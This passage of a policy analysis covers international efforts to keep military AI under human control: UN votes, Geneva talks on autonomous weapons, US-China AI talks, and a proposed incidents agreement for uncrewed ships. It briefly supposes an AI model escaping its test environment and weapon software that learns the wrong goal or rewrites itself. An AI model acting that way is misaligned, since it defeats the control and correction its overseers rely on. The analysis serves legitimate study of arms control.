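The UN General Assembly tried to go further than the two presidents on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear powers that have not done so to publish and carry out policies under which AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

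The resolution's preamble describes most of what went wrong in the example. It expresses concern about distorted information for decision-makers, shorter response times, malfunctions, intrusion and people's tendency to trust automated systems. The resolution also notes the US-Chinese affirmation and a French and British one, and calls for similar declarations from other states, but it cites none from Russia. It is not binding, despite the word "demands", because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

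The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, while China abstained. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani pointed out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

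France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it quoted their own policy with approval, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against human control. The nuclear powers may have objected to its scope, its request that they publish their policies, or its emphasis on disarmament.

The United States explained its position in general terms. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that session's nuclear resolutions cited a commitment to preventing nuclear war and a wish to make the UN "more efficient and fit for purpose". A few days earlier, American diplomats had predicted in the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would "improve international stability". Washington was more direct about a companion resolution on military AI as a whole. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes its objection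 to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. Klare considers the nuclear vote consistent with that outlook, but the quoted objection is not a stated reason for that vote.

Russia's vote fits its wider opposition to new international rules on military AI. Moscow also keeps the present state of Perimeter secret, so supporting a call for nuclear powers to publish policies on automated command would have been awkward. China's abstention is harder to interpret, because the resolution endorsed a principle that Xi had already affirmed. Beijing may have been unwilling to extend that principle from the launch decision to the rest of the command system, where a published policy could reveal how its warning network operates. These are inferences from the two countries' other positions, and their diplomats may have had different reasons.

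The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026, but it was unclear in early December whether members had voted on a successor. On 4 December, a conference of the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The conference's declaration explicitly included AI in early warning systems, which Biden and Xi had left out. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

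## Negotiations on military AI among the three powers

By December 2026 the United States, China and Russia had accepted no treaty limit on autonomy in weapons, even though their own officials, officers and researchers had written about the risk of losing control of AI. The Pentagon tells testers to look for unintended behaviour, Chinese researchers fear escalation that nobody can stop, and Russian officers have warned about weapons that rewrite their own software. The most recent progress was between Washington and Beijing, which agreed in September to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

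### A decade of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where China presented its five characteristics of such weapons in 2018. A group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text.

By the end of 2025, the experts had agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Support was also growing for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest, but governments still disagreed about which weapons belonged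 in which tier.

Delegates spent much of the 2025 session debating individual words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most other governments wanted to delete it, because lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon, and the word might exempt systems that only injure people or destroy equipment.

The word "identify" caused a similar dispute. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word would only narrow the rules. For example, one drone could identify vehicles as tanks and send the list to a second drone, which picks one and fires. Under the narrower wording, a government could argue that the rules cover neither drone because neither does all three things.

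The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise in the dispute over the human role. Most governments endorsed it. Austria and Pakistan held that existing law already implies such control, while the United States called it useful guidance rather than a legal requirement. On the US view, fielding a weapon without such control would not in itself break the law.

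In September 2026 the talks produced an agreed text. Nearly 130 countries accepted a definition of lethal autonomous weapons as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold calls the experts' September report heavily watered down. Both descriptions may be accurate, since removing disputed provisions is often the quickest way to reach consensus.

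### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties then met in Geneva for five days to decide what should follow. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted it within a year. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank in closed meetings between Friday afternoon and early Saturday:

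1. The original text would have had governments negotiate a binding protocol.
2. On Friday afternoon this became a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate".
3. Overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
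5. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The last deletion, of prohibitions and restrictions, may matter as much as the verb, because an instrument without them could just restate the law of war, which is roughly what Russia has wanted all along. The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

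Julien Thöni, the presiding Swiss ambassador, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate unattainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Thöni has a point, because the experts' previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the United States and Russia can each still veto whatever the experts write.

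Reports differ on how to divide the blame. JURIST holds both countries responsible, noting that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the weaker text to Russia's opposition. Løvold's headline names both countries, but most of the specific objections he describes are Russian, and some come from hallway reports. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

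Neither JURIST nor Løvold names China among the governments that weakened the text. China has said it would support negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". Because Russia and the United States objected, China did not have to show whether it meant this.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 countries that favour a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or are open to one. Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, either in the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN, as governments did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, China and Russia have joined neither ban and would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

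### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and since 2024 on another about military AI in general. The table combines the United Nations record for 2025 with the 2023 committee vote reported in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
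|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |

The main change has been in the US position. In 2024 the United States voted for the United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, but a year later it opposed both. Bruun and colleagues think the new administration, greater international tension and objections to particular wording probably explain the shift on autonomous weapons. Support elsewhere has hardly changed. The autonomous weapons resolution received 166 votes in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost the same total for 2026.

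These resolutions call for very little. The 2025 text on autonomous weapons urged governments to finish their work in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations", and the one on military AI scheduled three days of informal discussion for June 2026. Governments that vote against such mild requests presumably object to what might follow. China's milder voting record is weak evidence that it would accept limits, because agreeing to a discussion commits it to almost nothing.

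The UN resolution on military AI is more relevant to machine-speed escalation than the Geneva weapons talks are. The talks are mainly about the law of war, and an automated exchange of fire can start a war without breaking that law. Governments that sent their views on military AI to the UN secretary-general in 2025 mentioned miscalculation, unintended escalation, shorter decision times and loss of human control. Only 31 countries replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Two of the three powers then voted against continuing the discussion.

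### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 as an alternative to a treaty, and revised it that November. Countries that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee the most consequential military AI, that operators should understand its limits, and that forces should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The November revision removed the original text's call for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions.

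The declaration's present status is uncertain. The secretary-general's 2025 report still listed it among current initiatives, and it is consistent with the American preference for voluntary norms in Geneva. But because it is voluntary, the United States could stop promoting it if it lost interest. That would change little for American forces, because Directive 3000.09 already requires most of the same precautions for weapons.

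Support for the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, has also declined. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. The hosts postponed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, from September 2025 to February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. None of these texts was binding.

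### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

AI became a regular subject of talks between the US and China in 2026. Officials discussed it in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

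Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has explained these plans more fully than any other American official. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, he said the governments would discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also described the channel as a direct way to report serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

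It is unclear how much of this applies to armed forces, which the treasury secretary does not command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes warnings about incidents involving each side's "models", and notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The warnings would presumably cover an AI company's model that escaped its test environment, but might not cover a naval drone that lost its data link and strayed into foreign waters, especially if officials take "super intelligence" literally.

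The clearest military commitment came after Shenzhen, when Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who watches software start an attack and has a few seconds to cancel it is involved, so the US targeting doctrine's reported plans for "human monitoring" might already comply.

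At the summit, Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions do not rule out a bilateral arrangement, but Russia is not part of the talks.

### Why a numerical limit would fail

If the three powers agreed to a treaty limiting each to 500 autonomous attack drones, they would have to decide which drones to count. The Pentagon would count every drone that can choose and attack targets after activation. Under Russia's definition, Russia would exclude any drone whose operator plays some part, as well as anything it classed as ordnance. If the treaty used China's definition of unacceptable weapons, China could exclude any drone with a working stop command. The Pentagon might therefore declare 500 drones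 while Russia and China declared none, even if all three had bought similar machines.

Even with a common definition, inspectors could not count autonomous drones by sight. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and hard to disguise, so nuclear inspectors can count them, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look identical to one that doesn't. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to examine the software, from which they could learn what the drone recognizes as a target and which decoys would fool it. No armed force wants to give an opponent that information. Even with access to the software, inspectors might not be able to tell the drones apart, because engineers often cannot predict what a neural network will do from its internal values.

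Even if inspectors could confirm that all of a country's drones needed human approval, technicians could load different software the next day. A country could update 500 drones in hours, whereas rebuilding destroyed missiles takes months or years, which gives others time to notice and respond.

Engineers can make secret changes easier to detect by calculating a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, for inspectors to compare on later visits. But a fingerprint shows only that the software has changed, and armed forces update software constantly to fix faults and recognize new equipment. Inspectors would find many mismatches and have no easy way to identify the important one. A physical lock that blocks firing without an operator's signal would be easier to inspect, but the drone could not fire if an enemy jammed that signal.

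Because updates are so quick, governments cannot easily stop fearing that an opponent will be faster. If a supervised battery needs 20 seconds to fire and an automated one needs two, a government that keeps its promise could lose its battery to a government that cheats. Even if both would prefer that everyone wait 20 seconds, each knows that the other could switch to automatic fire on the first night of a war, so each has reason to keep an automatic mode ready. The limit might then hold only in peacetime, although the governments negotiated it for a crisis.

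### Smaller steps

Some analysts therefore propose rules for how machines behave where others can observe them. Their argument depends on rival governments sharing an interest in preventing a war that starts because two drones misread each other, even though each may want faster weapons than the other. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed such measures for CNAS in 2021, including an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. The Chinese journal articles on escalation strengthen their case.

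The simplest measure is for governments to notify each other of incidents. If a Chinese drone lost its link and flew towards Taiwan, a prompt message that nobody was controlling it could stop the other side from treating it as the start of an attack. Sending the message would be embarrassing and might encourage someone to capture the drone. A government could also describe a deliberate probe as a malfunction, but if it did this often, others would soon stop believing its warnings. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could carry such messages if both governments extended it to military systems and put officers on duty at each end.

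Agreed terms would help those officers understand, for example, whether "loss of control" meant a broken data link, a hacker or software that had failed to carry out an order. A bilateral glossary could be easier to write than the Geneva definition, because it would not determine which weapons anyone had to give up. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" does not help here, because it gives both sides a term that neither has publicly defined.

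Governments could also tell each other how they test military AI without handing over software. For example, the Pentagon could explain how it tests whether a stop command works under jamming without identifying which weapons failed. The exchange would be unequal at first because the United States publishes its main rules on testing autonomous weapons and China has no known public equivalent, so American officials would want something new in return. Both sides would also hesitate to discuss what their tests miss, though that may be the most useful information to share.

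Encounter rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft would build on existing agreements. In 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries adopted rules for encounters between their ships, and the next year they added rules for aircraft. Rules for uncrewed craft are needed because such craft have already been involved in incidents between the powers. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water.

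### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics doubt that a government's stated worries show it is willing to accept restraint. They can point to China's ban, which covers almost nothing, and to its warnings about American AI. A government can use such language to slow a rival down, or to look responsible to countries that want a treaty. The United States is open to the same suspicion because it promoted responsible military AI in 2023 but declined to sign a non-binding declaration on it in 2026.

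China's refusal to use crisis channels, as in 2022 and 2023, is a more serious objection. Chinese officials have sometimes compared crisis arrangements to seat belts for speeding drivers. Their argument is that if American forces feel safer near China's coast, more of them will come. Beijing sees some risk of an accident as useful because it keeps them away. Existing rules on encounters in the air have not always changed behaviour either. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

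This record is a good reason not to rely on a telephone call in a crisis, but it is a weaker argument against rules that work without one. A Chinese commander may want to make an American pilot nervous, but dangerous manoeuvres cannot intimidate a drone and might cause its software to respond unpredictably. China therefore has less to gain from such manoeuvres against uncrewed craft, unless it wants to capture or destroy them. Encounter rules also do not depend on either side's sincerity, because each can see on radar whether the other is following them.

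### An incidents agreement for uncrewed ships

The usual model for an agreement on military AI is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. It required captains to keep clear of each other, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers, but it did not limit the number or type of ships. The navies exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them.

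Those rules assumed that a captain was aboard. Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol boat, both uncrewed and armed, approach each other near a disputed reef at a combined speed of 60 knots, or one nautical mile a minute. The American boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing net, and the Chinese boat's software classifies the turn as an attempt to ram. The Chinese boat fires a warning shot, which the American software treats as an attack. If the boats were two nautical miles apart when the turn began, officers ashore would have at most two minutes to understand what was happening.

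An agreement could reduce the danger by fixing the boats' behaviour in advance. The rules might be these:

| Rule | What each side would have to reveal |
|---|---|
| Broadcast a signal that no crew is aboard | Which vessels are uncrewed |
| Keep two miles apart and do not point weapons or targeting radar | Very little, since the other side can observe compliance |
| Slow down and hold a steady course after losing contact with the operator | How the vessel behaves under jamming |
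| Name a duty officer who can order the vessel to withdraw | Which headquarters is responsible, and roughly how fast it can act |
| Exchange records after a collision or shooting | Some navigation and sensor data |

Under these rules, the American boat would have begun to turn away well before the boats were within two miles of each other, and its later swerve would have been less likely to look like ramming. The Chinese boat would have kept its weapon pointed elsewhere. If the officers needed ten minutes to talk before the boats met, they would have to start when the boats were ten miles apart, so the agreement might also require an automatic alert at that distance.

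The agreement would mainly address machine-speed escalation. It would be less useful against technical failure, because a boat with faulty steering could still hit another ship, though its owner would have a recognized way to explain the collision. An adversary who took over a boat could break every rule under its owner's flag. A forged signal could also make a crewed ship look uncrewed, so the navies would need a way to authenticate the broadcasts. The agreement would help least with misalignment. If software had learned the wrong goal, the first sign might be a pattern of odd incidents, which officers could notice when they compared records at the annual meeting.

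The agreement would be meant to stop the two navies from starting a war by accident, and would not restrain them once a war had begun. It would not require inspections, and neither navy would have to disclose its source code, target lists or number of boats. A later software update would matter only if it changed how the boats behaved.

The rule on lost contact would be the hardest to accept. If China knew that an American boat slowed down whenever its link failed, a Chinese crew could jam the link and tow the boat away. American planners would prefer to keep the boat's response secret, or to let it escape or defend itself. The agreement would therefore also have to forbid both sides from jamming, boarding or towing each other's uncrewed vessels in peacetime, and require them to promptly return any that drifted ashore. China could no longer seize an American uncrewed vessel, as it did in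 2016, and the United States would have to accept the same restriction when a Chinese vessel stopped near an American base.
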